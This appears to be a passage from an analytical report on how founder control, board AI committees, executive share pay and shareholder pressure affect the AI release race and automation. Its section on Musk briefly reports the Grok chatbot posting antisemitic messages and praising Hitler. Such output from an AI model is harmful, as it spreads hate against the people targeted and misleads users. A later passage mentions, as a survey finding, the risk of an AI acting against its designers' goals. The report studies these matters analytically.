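In October 2026 Meta's board agreed to create a class of non-voting shares. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, explains that Meta can use them to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without diluting Mark Zuckerberg's control. But AI may not have been the main reason. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, reports that Meta could already have raised about $700 billion before he lost his voting majority. The new shares would also let him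 pay a proposed state wealth tax without selling voting shares. Barrett (2026), in *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California*, reports that the arrangement depends on his staying for eight years.

By October 28, shareholders had sued to block the plan, as Dina (2026) reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*. Facebook abandoned its earlier plan in 2017, just before a similar suit came to trial.

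Outside investors still have one way to influence Meta, which is to refuse to buy new shares. This matters more as Meta's spending outruns its income. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, argues that Meta may need to raise money as soon as autumn 2026, when Alphabet, SpaceX and OpenAI could also be seeking investors.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin had the votes to control Alphabet both when Google held back LaMDA and when it hurried to announce Bard after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early 2025, Brin reportedly told staff working on Google's Gemini models that the final race to artificial general intelligence had begun, and recommended a 60-hour week. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $53 billion in 2024 to about $91 billion in 2025.

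Musk has the firmest control. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that he would hold about 82% of the votes after its share sale. His special shares let him elect most of the board, and he is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. As a controlled company, SpaceX can also skip some of Nasdaq's governance rules, including the usual requirement that a majority of directors be independent.

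Musk also says AI is dangerous. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same year. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day without publishing a safety report, although Musk had the power to delay the launch.

Musk's SpaceX has increased its AI spending since going public. It spent $7.72 billion on AI in the first quarter of 2026, before it listed, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, and $16.44 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes's *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Part of this spending supports other companies' models, because SpaceX leases computing power to Anthropic and Google. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating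 profit as public company*, cites forecasts that its total capital spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028. Sulaeman (2026), in *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision*, thinks investors should have demanded better governance before buying in, and that those racing for the upside should not ignore harm to outsiders.

Founder control alone does not explain the race. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and it spent about $88 billion on capital projects in the year to June 2025. At Meta, control let Zuckerberg keep going when investors objected. A founder who wanted to slow down could also ignore investors. The nearest example among these companies is Google, which held back LaMDA until a rival released a chatbot.

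### Committees that oversee AI

Few American companies say that their boards oversee AI. ISS-Corporate's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 companies, or 8%, disclosed such oversight. It is much more common at the largest firms. Nearly half of the Fortune 100 have assigned it to a particular committee, often the audit committee, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026).

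The forum's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies listed at least one director with AI experience in 2026, up from 11% four years earlier, but only 5% of all directors had such experience. Companies decide for themselves what counts as experience, so even 5% may be an overestimate.

Most of these committees review AI strategy, deployment and risks and then advise the full board. Their advice can still affect a launch, because an executive who has to explain a failed safety test to a committee may fix the problem first. A board could also require the committee's consent before each release, which would let the committee delay or veto it. Delaware law lets boards delegate most of their powers to committees, although the full board could normally take this power back if a delay became expensive. OpenAI's safety committee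 is one of the few that can halt a release. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a pledge on board oversight.

An advisory committee appeals to directors partly because it helps them meet their duty of oversight, even if it never delays anything. The spread of AI committees is therefore evidence that boards are paying attention to AI, but weak evidence that any of them will slow AI deployment.

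### What the largest companies admit about AI

Outsiders can read what a company publishes, but they cannot watch its board discuss AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The documents included an annual report from every company. A language model searched passages for any of 24 risks from AI, such as discrimination, fraud or mass unemployment, and human reviewers checked the result for each company and risk. The researchers also invited companies to submit corrections, and 16 replied.

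Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, compared with an estimated 62% (±8 percentage points) of the largest 1,000. None of the top 100 acknowledged "competitive dynamics", meaning a race in which developers or states deploy AI at the expense of safety. In a companion survey, 272 experts had ranked this among the most severe dangers. Only three companies acknowledged inequality and unemployment. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned that an AI might act against the goals of its designers or users.

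These figures seem to conflict with a count by the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025 (PR Newswire, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). The samples differ, and a company can also call AI a risk because a competitor might adopt it faster. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research showing that American companies' annual filings mainly discuss legal and competitive concerns. Many boards have warned investors that their company could fall behind in the race, but almost none have mentioned risks created by the race itself.

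A company that understands a danger may still keep quiet about it on its lawyers' advice. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the largest 100 companies reported some safeguards but rarely said which risk a safeguard addressed. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed at the time, and most of the documents date from before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's later warning to investors about existential risks shows that a listed company can be much franker, at least when its founders hold most of the votes.

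## Executive pay tied to the share price

A director might own $2 million of a large insurer's shares, but its chief executive, who usually proposes launch dates and automation plans, could easily hold $50 million. Boards pay executives in shares to make them care about shareholders' returns. Whether this also makes executives hurry depends on when they can sell, which targets they have to meet, and whether the company itself suffers if a launch goes wrong.

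### How share pay works

A share grant gives an executive company stock that becomes theirs to keep or sell on a later vesting date. The stock may vest all at once or in yearly instalments, and an executive who leaves early usually forfeits any unvested stock. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. If the shares rise from $50 to $60, an option to buy at $50 is worth $10 when the executive uses it. If the shares fall below $50, the option is worth nothing, no matter how far they fall.

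Many boards add performance targets, such as a level of profit or a shareholder return higher than other companies achieve, and the number of shares the executive receives depends on the result. An executive who is narrowly short of a target as the deadline approaches has a strong reason to bring a launch forward.

Two numbers describe most of the resulting incentive. The first is the sensitivity of wealth to the share price, meaning how much an executive gains when the price rises by 1%:

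sensitivity = 1% × share price × (shares + delta × options)

Delta converts options into an equivalent number of shares. An option with a delta of 0.6 gains about 60 cents when the share price rises by a dollar. An executive with 400,000 shares and a million such options has the equivalent of a million shares. If the share price is $50, a 1% rise is worth $500,000 to the executive.

The second number is the duration of pay, which is the average wait until it vests, weighted by value:

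duration = sum of (value of each part × years until it vests) / total value

If an executive receives $2 million in cash now and $8 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years, the duration of the pay is two years. If all the shares instead vest after five years, the duration is four years. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) cites earlier work showing that most grants take three to five years to vest fully, and that pay has a longer duration at companies that do more research.

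### The same launch under different vesting schedules

Suppose an executive holds $50 million of unvested shares and must decide whether to launch a model now or delay it. A delay would leave the share price unchanged. Launching would raise the price by 10%, but midway through the third year a flaw in the model would become public and the price would drop to 20% below today's level. The executive knows about the flaw, but investors do not. The executive sells shares as soon as they vest.

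| When the shares vest | Executive's gain or loss from launching now |
| --- | --- |
| All after one year | +$5 million |
| Equal yearly parts over three years | 0 |
| Equal yearly parts over four years | −$2.5 million |
| Equal yearly parts over five years | −$4 million |
| All after five years | −$10 million |

Launching pays the executive only if more than two thirds of the shares vest before the flaw emerges. For this sort of reason, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried have proposed keeping executives' shares in escrow for longer, according to VoxEU's *Long-term consequences of short-term incentives*. In 2017 the British government proposed raising the minimum vesting period from three years to five.

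The temptation exists only because investors don't know about the flaw. If they had read the safety team's report, the share price would fall on launch day, and even an executive whose shares vested after one year would prefer to wait. Publishing test results could therefore have some of the same effect as a longer vesting period.

Longer vesting makes an executive more patient, but not more cautious. Suppose the 10% gain would last if the flaw never caused trouble. An executive whose shares all vest after five years would still profit on average from launching if the chance of trouble were below one in three. If the executive instead held options that expire after five years, launching would be attractive at almost any level of risk, because the options would pay out only if the company launched and avoided disaster.

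Edmans and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a large unvested holding may even lead executives to chase short-term results, because they would forfeit the shares if the board dismissed them.

### Harm that never reaches the share price

Suppose instead that the launch raises the share price by 10% permanently, but criminals use the model to attack hospitals, causing $3 billion in losses that the company never has to pay. The executive gains $5 million whether the shares vest after one year, five years or twenty, because the hospitals' losses never affect the share price.

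If the company is worth $20 billion and a court orders it to pay the $3 billion in the fourth year, the launch costs shareholders 5% overall. An executive with five-year vesting loses $2.5 million and would rather delay. One with one-year vesting has already sold and still gains $5 million. Liability makes the share price reflect the harm, and longer vesting means the executive still owns shares when the price falls. A regulator who wanted executives to take hospitals' losses into account would probably need both.

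Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, concludes in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022) that lengthening the stock market's time horizon would do little or nothing to slow climate change. In *Does stock market short-termism make capitalism irresponsible?* (2022), he instead blames companies' ability to push environmental costs onto others. ExxonMobil fits his argument well. It has long made its senior executives wait ten years for half of each share grant, far longer than most companies do, yet it has remained one of the world's largest oil producers.

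Even when a disaster destroys the company, an executive's loss on shares reflects only part of the harm. Our hypothetical executive can lose at most $50 million in shares, however many other people the disaster hurts.

### What executives say, and what they do when shares vest

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. The survey also found that 78% would sacrifice value to make earnings smoother. They meant small or moderate sacrifices, though people often quote this result as if executives would do serious damage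 to hit a quarterly target.

One question in the survey described a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the project left earnings exactly at analysts' forecast, and at 59% if it pushed earnings ten cents a share below the forecast. The project was hypothetical, and only about a tenth of those approached responded, but executives have little reason to exaggerate their own bad behaviour.

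The interviews suggested that executives cared more about their careers than about short-run pay. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive told Graham and colleagues. A longer vesting period would not remove the fear of being fired for missing a target.

Edmans and colleagues studied what chief executives did as the amount of their stock and options due to vest varied from quarter to quarter. That amount depends mostly on grants the board made years earlier. Comparing executives with more and less short-term pay would not prove much, because boards choose pay to suit the company. The sample covered 26,724 quarters in the careers of American chief executives, with pay data from 2006 to 2010.

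When a chief executive had one standard deviation more equity vesting than usual, investment growth fell by the equivalent of 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year for the median company. The executives also sold more shares in those quarters, and their companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts. Chief executives tended to sell just after such forecasts.

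The cuts might have been good for the companies if chief executives normally spend too much and an approaching vesting date makes them drop wasteful projects. Edmans and colleagues found no sign of wider efficiency gains in costs or sales growth, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out. They also considered whether boards had timed the vesting dates to coincide with poor investment opportunities, but the result held when they used only grants at least two years old.

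*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, 2019), a follow-up, tested whether such decisions damage the company, which is harder to show. It found that vesting equity made share buybacks and takeovers more likely, and that shareholders' returns over the following years were worse. Together the two studies are good evidence that vesting dates affect major decisions, but the measured effect on investment is modest, and neither study covered product launches.

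### Patient executives may build faster

In most of this research, short-termism means investing too little. An OpenAI or Google executive who cared only about this year's share price might release a finished model too early, but might also cut the research budget for the next one. Longer vesting periods for executives' stock would discourage both the early release and the budget cut.

The best evidence on the effects of longer-term pay comes from Flammer and Bansal's *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017). They collected 808 shareholder proposals from 1997 to 2012 that asked American companies to use more long-term pay, such as restricted shares. Companies where a proposal barely passed should be much like companies where one barely failed, so the outcome of a close vote is almost random. In these close votes, passing raised the share price by about 1.1% on the day of the vote,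 relative to failing.

Profits dipped slightly at first, though this could have been chance. Two to four years later, return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Research spending, which had averaged 3.9% of assets, rose by roughly half a percentage point, and the companies' patents included more big successes and more failures. The companies also scored better on their treatment of employees and the environment.

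Only 65 of the votes were within five percentage points of the threshold, so the estimates are imprecise. The proposals were also non-binding, although long-term pay did rise after they passed. If the results carry over to AI, long-term pay would lead a developer to do more research, and riskier research, and to give somewhat more attention to its reputation. That could speed up the release race, as with the Massachusetts companies whose staggered boards made them more patient.

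Researchers have also looked for short-termism by comparing listed companies with private ones, whose owners don't watch a daily share price. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched American companies by size and industry. The private ones invested 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones 3.7%. Private companies' investment also responded 4.4 times as strongly to sales growth, which the researchers used as a sign of good opportunities. The gap in responsiveness was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news and disappeared where they don't react, as one would expect if stock market pressure were the cause.

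But the pattern did not hold for the largest tenth of listed companies, which responded to opportunities even more strongly than the private ones. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta belong to that group. Asker and colleagues also had no data on research spending at private companies. Their study therefore gives reason to worry about short-termism at a small listed insurer, but it is weak evidence about the biggest AI developers.

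### Kaplan, Roe and the AI spending boom

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), the economist Steven Kaplan doubts that American companies as a whole are short-termist. He points out that critics have made this complaint since the late 1970s. If they had been right, decades of neglected investment should have left companies weak. Instead, profits were near a post-war high as a share of the economy. Venture capital funds should also have made unusually large returns by backing the projects that big companies ignored, but since the early 2000s they had not. And investors were paying almost 29 times long-run average earnings for shares, compared with a historical median of 16, which would be odd if they expected companies to stagnate.

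Kaplan's first point is less decisive than it looks, because high profits can come from weak competition or from a smaller share of income going to workers. His evidence also covers the whole economy, so some executives could still be cutting research before their shares vest. Roe (2022) accepts that possibility but argues that findings about particular companies, including those with short-vesting options, need not add up to an economy-wide problem, partly because other companies can take up the projects those companies drop.

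This argument is weaker for frontier AI. If one chief executive rushes out a dangerous model because of a vesting date, the patience of other companies does not undo the harm.

Investors' recent behaviour is a stronger objection to blaming the race on short-termism. They have funded enormous spending on AI years before most of it could earn a profit, which they probably wouldn't have done if they cared only about the next quarter. Examples include Anthropic's record share sale and the rise in Meta's shares despite its negative free cash flow.

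Investors can be willing to wait years for profits and still want to see rapid progress. A developer that must raise tens of billions of dollars for its next model needs to show that its current one is competitive, so even an executive whose shares vest in ten years has a reason to launch now. Roe's *Missing the Target* (2022) argues that selfishness does more social damage than short horizons. The release race seems to fit that view, since developers are making very long-term bets while much of the risk falls on other people.

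### Tesla's award to Musk

Some pay directly rewards putting AI into use. On November 6, 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a ten-year award that could give Elon Musk another 12% of the company, with over 75% of votes cast in favour, according to *Tesla's Mega Grant to Musk* (2025) by the pay consultancy Meridian.

The award has 12 parts, and each requires Tesla to meet a market-value goal and an operational goal. Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, said in an interview filed by Tesla (2025) that the first market-value goal was $2 trillion, almost double the company's value at the time. The next nine goals rise by $500 billion each and the last two by $1 trillion each, reaching $8.5 trillion. At that value, 12% of Tesla would be worth about $1 trillion.

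The operational goals include a million robots, a million robotaxis and 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software. Others require annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation to rise from $13 billion to as much as $400 billion. Another goal is to have delivered 20 million vehicles in total, which would take average sales of only 1.2 million cars a year, according to a press article that Tesla filed with regulators.

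By the usual test, this award is very long-term. Musk must stay as chief executive or as the executive in charge of products or operations, according to the trade publication Verdict, and even the shares he earns early do not vest for at least seven and a half years. But the product goals are numbers of machines and subscriptions, and none measures safety. If Tesla delayed its robotaxis for a year to reduce crashes, Musk would have one year less to reach the goal of one million. He still has an indirect reason to be careful, because a serious accident could reduce Tesla's market value and stop him from meeting the award's market-value targets.

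It is hard to know how much the award changes Musk's decisions. He already owned more than a tenth of Tesla, so a rise in its share price would have made him much richer anyway. Verdict reports that during negotiations he suggested he might leave unless he received guarantees about his voting interest, so he may have wanted the votes more than the money.

### Rewards for AI at other companies

Most AI executives have more conventional contracts. Microsoft paid its chief executive, Satya Nadella, $96.5 million for the year to June 2025, mostly in shares, and its board praised him for making the company a leader in AI. More than half of the shares in Alphabet's 2022 award to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, depended on how Alphabet's shareholder return compared with that of other S&P 100 companies.

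Relative targets like Alphabet's are common because they keep executives from being rewarded for a rise in the whole market. In a deployment race, they also discourage restraint. In the five-insurer example, a firm that held back alone lost profit while its rivals gained, so it fell behind them by more than its own loss. If all five held back, none would move ahead of the others. An executive paid only for beating those rivals would therefore lose more by holding back alone than one paid for profit, and would gain nothing from a successful joint slowdown. This effect is weaker for Pichai because Alphabet's comparison group is much broader than its AI competitors.

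OpenAI released models as quickly as competitors whose leaders held billions of dollars in shares, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had long said that he owned no shares in it directly. He also received no stake when the company reorganised in October 2025. Share pay therefore does not explain OpenAI's pace. Altman may have been motivated by influence, by a belief that OpenAI should lead, or by the need to keep raising money, and changing how his pay vested would not have affected any of these.

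Ordinary employers have begun to reward staff for using AI too. In 2025 the British law firm Shoosmiths offered a £1 million bonus pool if its staff entered a million prompts into Microsoft's Copilot within a year. At about a pound per prompt, the bonus gives a lawyer who finds the tool unreliable a small reason to keep using it, and the firm could mistake the prompt count for evidence that the tool works. Meta focused on results instead, telling employees that their performance reviews from 2026 would consider what they had achieved with AI.

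### Can pay reward caution?

Microsoft has made the best-known attempt among large AI companies to tie executive pay to security. After Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email accounts in 2023, a government review board criticised Microsoft's security culture. The company then announced that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus.

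The pay tied to security is small compared with what an executive can gain from shares. Suppose an executive has a target bonus of $4 million, of which 30% depends on individual performance, and a third of that part, or $400,000, depends on security. If the executive also holds $50 million of shares, a 0.8% change in the share price would matter as much, and the early launch in the example above would be worth more than 12 times as much. In 2024 Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and it cut the bonus roughly in half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because of his share awards.

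Small bonuses may still have some effect, since managers can learn from them what the board will ask about. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) studied companies that tied executive pay to social and environmental goals. The proportion of S&P 500 companies doing this rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013, and those that adopted such pay became more focused on the long term and more valuable. An earlier version of the study reports that they also took more social and environmental initiatives. Companies chose whether to adopt these goals, so some may have been improving already.

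It is especially difficult to design bonuses that account for rare disasters. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill. Transocean still paid its executives safety bonuses that year because its overall rate of injuries and incidents had been good. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to the victims' families. An AI developer could make the same mistake by rewarding a low number of reported incidents, which would also give staff a reason not to report them. It might do better to tie bonuses to whether outside testers finished their work before each launch.

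Boards can also take pay back after something goes wrong. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses executives earned on the basis of misstated accounts. This rule would not cover the release of a dangerous model, because that is not an accounting error. But a company can write a broader clawback into its contracts. Wells Fargo's board took back $75 million from two former executives in 2017 after staff had opened millions of unauthorised accounts. Cancelling shares that have not yet vested is much easier than recovering money someone has already spent.

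Holding periods after departure deal with executives who leave before the damage appears. If the executive in the vesting example could retire after one year and sell everything, launching would again be worth $5 million to them. Under British governance rules, companies should set a policy on shareholdings after employment, and investors there usually expect departing executives to keep a substantial holding for two years. Two years would just cover the flaw that emerged in the third year, but not one that took five years to appear.

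Debt-like pay is meant to discourage executives from taking risks that could ruin the company. Instead of receiving shares, the executive is owed a fixed sum in, say, ten years and loses it if the company fails. The executive then gains nothing from a launch that might raise the share price by 10%, but is worse off if it makes the company more likely to fail. UBS, the Swiss bank, has paid part of its bonuses this way since 2012, and senior staff lose the money if the bank's capital falls too low. When American companies first had to disclose executives' pensions and deferred pay in 2007, Chenyang Wei and David Yermack found that bonds rose and shares fell at companies that owed their chief executives a lot. Investors evidently expected those executives to take fewer risks.

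This is probably the most promising pay design for the release race, because it both removes the reward for winning and penalizes disaster. But it protects outsiders only from disasters that would also destroy the company. A board could instead cancel the payment if the company's models caused a defined amount of public harm, whether or not the company survived. Shareholders who profit from speed would have little reason to ask for such a contract, and if only one developer used it, that developer might struggle to hire executives.

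### Employees with shares

At frontier developers, researchers and engineers often have much of their wealth in company stock. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff were waiting to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. His removal put that sale in doubt. Many employees admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, so it is impossible to say how much the money influenced the staff's threat to leave. But a board that wants to delay a model just before a share sale should expect opposition from employees as well as the chief executive.

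Owning shares can also discourage employees from giving warnings. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements that threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they did not promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

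Employees who do not want to be rich can face a similar pressure, because a person who plans to donate shares still wants them to be valuable. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

These employees' financial interests do not determine their views. Many of the 1,200 who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition presumably own shares in the companies they want to slow down. However, they asked for the whole industry to slow, which would cost them much less than if their own employer waited while its rivals carried on.

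## Does shareholder pressure make firms automate more?

An executive paid in shares has a reason to cut costs, and replacing staff with AI is one way to do that. There is good evidence that shareholder pressure reduces workers' share of what a company produces, and some evidence that owners speed up automation at companies that have fallen behind. Critics often conclude that this pressure pushes automation past the efficient level, but the main studies of ownership do not test that claim.

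### What each claim would need

The labour share is the part of a firm's value added that goes to its employees as pay. To show that shareholder pressure reduces this share, researchers need figures for pay and output before and after the pressure rises, both at the affected firms and at similar firms where the pressure did not rise.

To tell whether a firm has automated, researchers need to count robots, software or tasks handed to machines, because a wage bill can also fall when the firm cuts pay or shrinks. Output per worker is a useful check, because it should rise if machines have replaced people and production has stayed the same.

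Excessive automation is harder to show because it has to be measured against a benchmark. In the model of the five insurers, the benchmark is the automation rate that maximises their joint profit, so the evidence would have to show that one firm's layoffs reduce its rivals' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite theories in which a firm automates too much even without competitors. In one, by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, firms ignore the hardship of displaced workers who cannot borrow while they look for new jobs.

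In another model, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, firms automate tasks because the people doing them are well paid. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $30 an hour, and the handler's work would be worth $22 an hour anywhere else. Software that does the job for $25 an hour saves the insurer $5 an hour. But the economy has spent $25 to free up work worth $22, so it is $3 worse off for each hour automated. The extra $8 an hour the handler earned is called a rent, and a firm that pays its staff more when it does well is sharing rents with them.

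### Managers with business degrees

Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied what happens when a chief executive with a business degree replaces one without. They followed about 1,300 listed American companies and 2,366 Danish ones that made this change for the first time, and compared them with companies that never had a chief executive with a business degree.

| Change after the appointment | United States | Denmark |
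| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages, after five years | −6% | −3% |
| Labour share, after five years | −5 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Return on assets | +1.6 percentage points | +1.5 percentage points |
| Employment, sales and investment | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Robot purchases | Not measured | No detectable change |

A company might choose a manager with a business degree because it is in trouble and already plans to cut pay. To check for this, Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or died, and found similar effects. They also studied Danish exporters whose foreign customers suddenly bought more. When value added per worker rose by 10% for this reason, managers without business degrees raised wages by 1.7%, while those with business degrees did not raise them.

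This is strong evidence that managers' attitudes affect workers' share, and mild evidence against the idea that those attitudes increase automation. The evidence on automation is only mild because few Danish companies were buying robots from 1995 to 2011, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A business degree is also an imperfect stand-in for shareholder pressure. In the American companies, managers with business degrees put more emphasis on shareholder value in annual reports, but they may have believed in it without pressure from investors.

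Cutting pay can make automation less attractive. If the insurer's new chief executive lowers the claims handler's wage from $30 to $24 an hour, the $25-an-hour software no longer saves money. Shareholder pressure could therefore both reduce workers' share and slow automation.

### Large shareholders

In *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor*, Falato, Kim and von Wachter (2022) studied ownership and employment at American workplaces from 1982 to 2015, using more than seven million yearly observations. When the largest institutional investor, such as a pension fund or fund manager, held 10 percentage points more of a company, employment at each of its workplaces was about 2% lower, and so was the wage bill.

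Investors may buy into companies that are about to shrink anyway. The Chicago Fed's *Shareholder Power and Workers’ Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), a later summary of the research, describes a comparison that partly addresses this problem. In one group of companies, investors with stakes of at least 5% raised their combined holding by more than 5 percentage points within a year. In the other, institutions as a whole bought a similar amount, but large investors' combined holding did not jump. Jobs and payroll fell by 2% to 2.5% in the first group relative to the second. Over the next six years, ordinary employees lost about 10% of one year's pay and chief executives lost 63%, while shareholders' returns rose.

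Neither publication reports a measure of automation. Revenue per employee fell at first and then returned to about its earlier level, whereas it should have risen if machines had taken over the work. The companies seem to have shrunk and paid people less. Company accounts could still hide a little automation, because a 2% cut in staff with unchanged sales raises revenue per employee by only about 2%.

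The type of investor also matters. Falato and colleagues found the loss of jobs and pay only where investors were activists or held a few large stakes for a long time. Funds that behave like index trackers, which own a little of everything, had no such effect. An insurer whose largest shareholders are index funds would probably face much less pressure to cut staff.

The Chicago Fed summary attributes 38% of the fall in America's labour share since 1980 to more powerful shareholders, while Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about 20% to managers with business degrees. These estimates should not be added, since powerful shareholders may be choosing such managers. Both also extrapolate from individual companies to the whole economy, which could overstate the effect if other employers hired the workers who lost out.

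### Hedge funds and buyouts

The best evidence that owners can speed up automation comes from activist hedge funds. Brav, Jiang and Kim (2015), in *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, matched 368 campaigns between 1994 and 2007 to census records of the target companies' factories. In the three years after a fund intervened, output per hour of labour rose by 8% to 9%. Hourly wages rose by only about 1% and total hours worked fell by about 4%, but either change could have been due to chance.

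When the funds arrived, the factories had been spending less on computers than others in their industries, but they caught up within two years. Productivity also rose more at the factories that increased computer spending most. Computers do not always replace people, but this pattern would be expected if the funds had pushed managers to adopt technology they had been putting off.

The funds might have picked companies that were about to improve. To test this, Brav and colleagues used an American rule that makes a large shareholder file a different form once it intends to influence the company. Over three years, return on assets improved by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points more at companies where a fund switched from the passive form to the activist one than at companies where funds stayed passive. The result was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for differences between industries.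 They ran this test on profits and productivity but not on computer spending, so the evidence that activists caused the extra spending is weaker than the evidence that they raised profits.

Private equity firms have more power over companies than hedge funds do because they buy them whole, usually planning to sell them after several years. Olsson and Tåg (2016), in *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization*, followed workers at Swedish companies that private equity firms bought between 2002 and 2008. On average, these workers were no more likely to become unemployed than similar workers elsewhere. But at companies that had been less productive than their peers, unemployment nearly doubled among people doing routine tasks, rising by about 10 percentage points. Most of those who lost their jobs found new ones within a year.

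Olsson and Tåg did not observe automation directly, though it would explain why routine workers suffered most. They inferred it partly from a rise in the companies' intangible assets, which include software but can also help a company move work abroad. Unemployment rose almost as much among people whose jobs could be done in another country as among routine workers.

Some workers benefit from new technology under private equity owners. Agrawal and Tambe (2016), in *Private equity and workers' career paths*, found that many employees of companies bought by private equity firms gained transferable computer skills and later had better jobs and pay than they would otherwise have had. The two studies are compatible, since an insurer's new claims system could make a data-entry clerk redundant and a claims analyst more employable.

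Some owners say openly that they want technology to replace people. Before private equity investors took over the audience measurement company Nielsen in 2022, a report said that one of them wanted the company to "rely less on people". Hundreds of layoffs followed in January 2023, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a group that campaigns against the industry's practices. Nielsen might have cut those jobs under any owner, so the case is better evidence of the investor's aims than of its effect on jobs.

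### Whether the extra automation is excessive

A company's productivity does not include the sales its rivals lose, so higher productivity at the hedge funds' target companies doesn't establish that the interventions are efficient overall. In the five-insurer example, each firm profits most by automating 63% of tasks, but 35% would be best for all five together. Suppose one insurer's complacent chief executive automates only 50% of tasks, and an activist investor pushes that to 63%. The insurer gains about 0.8% of its original wage bill. Each of its four rivals loses about 0.9%, so their combined loss is more than four times the insurer's gain.

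Researchers could look for the effect of lost wages on rivals' sales by tracking those sales after an activist investor arrives, but they would have to separate it from the effect of ordinary competition. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, cite earlier work showing that factories with robots often grow at their competitors' expense. A rival can therefore lose sales even if every displaced worker quickly finds another job.

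Firms can automate too much even without shareholder pressure. A family that owns an insurer outright and wants the highest profit would also choose 63%. Outside shareholders make the problem worse only where managers would otherwise have automated less than the most profitable amount, whether out of laziness, caution or loyalty to their staff.

### Workers on the board

If powerful shareholders speed up automation, powerful workers might slow it down. Germany provides a good test. Its stock corporations have a supervisory board, which appoints the executives and takes part in large investment decisions. Until August 1994, every such company had to let employees elect at least a third of this board. A new law then dropped the requirement for newly formed companies with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones.

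*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares companies formed shortly before and after the change. It uses companies with another legal form, which the law did not affect, to account for other differences between older and newer firms. Companies with worker directors had 40% to 50% more fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery, and more capital per employee. Value added per employee was 16% to 21% higher. These companies did not employ fewer people, and they outsourced less of their production and paid barely higher wages.

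These results contradict a well-known theory that owners will stop investing once workers gain power, for fear that the workers will take the profits as higher pay. Jäger and colleagues later concluded, more cautiously, that worker directors increase investment "if anything". Fixed capital is also a rough measure of automation, since a new warehouse may replace nobody. But nothing in the study suggests that worker directors kept labour-saving equipment out. With a third of the seats, they could not have outvoted the shareholders' directors. They may also have preferred new machines to dividends, because machines keep the money inside the company.

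### Works councils and robots

German employees can also elect a works council, a committee that represents them at a particular workplace. It can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it, and it has a say over matters such as working hours and monitoring. It has weaker rights over new technology, mainly the right to be consulted.

Findeisen and colleagues studied German workplaces that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers there with similar workers at workplaces without robots, separately for workplaces with and without a works council. Councils did not hinder robot adoption. The arrival of robots made production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay, but only at workplaces with a council. Councils also prevented pay cuts for older workers and those doing routine manual tasks, who earned about 3.5% more as a result.

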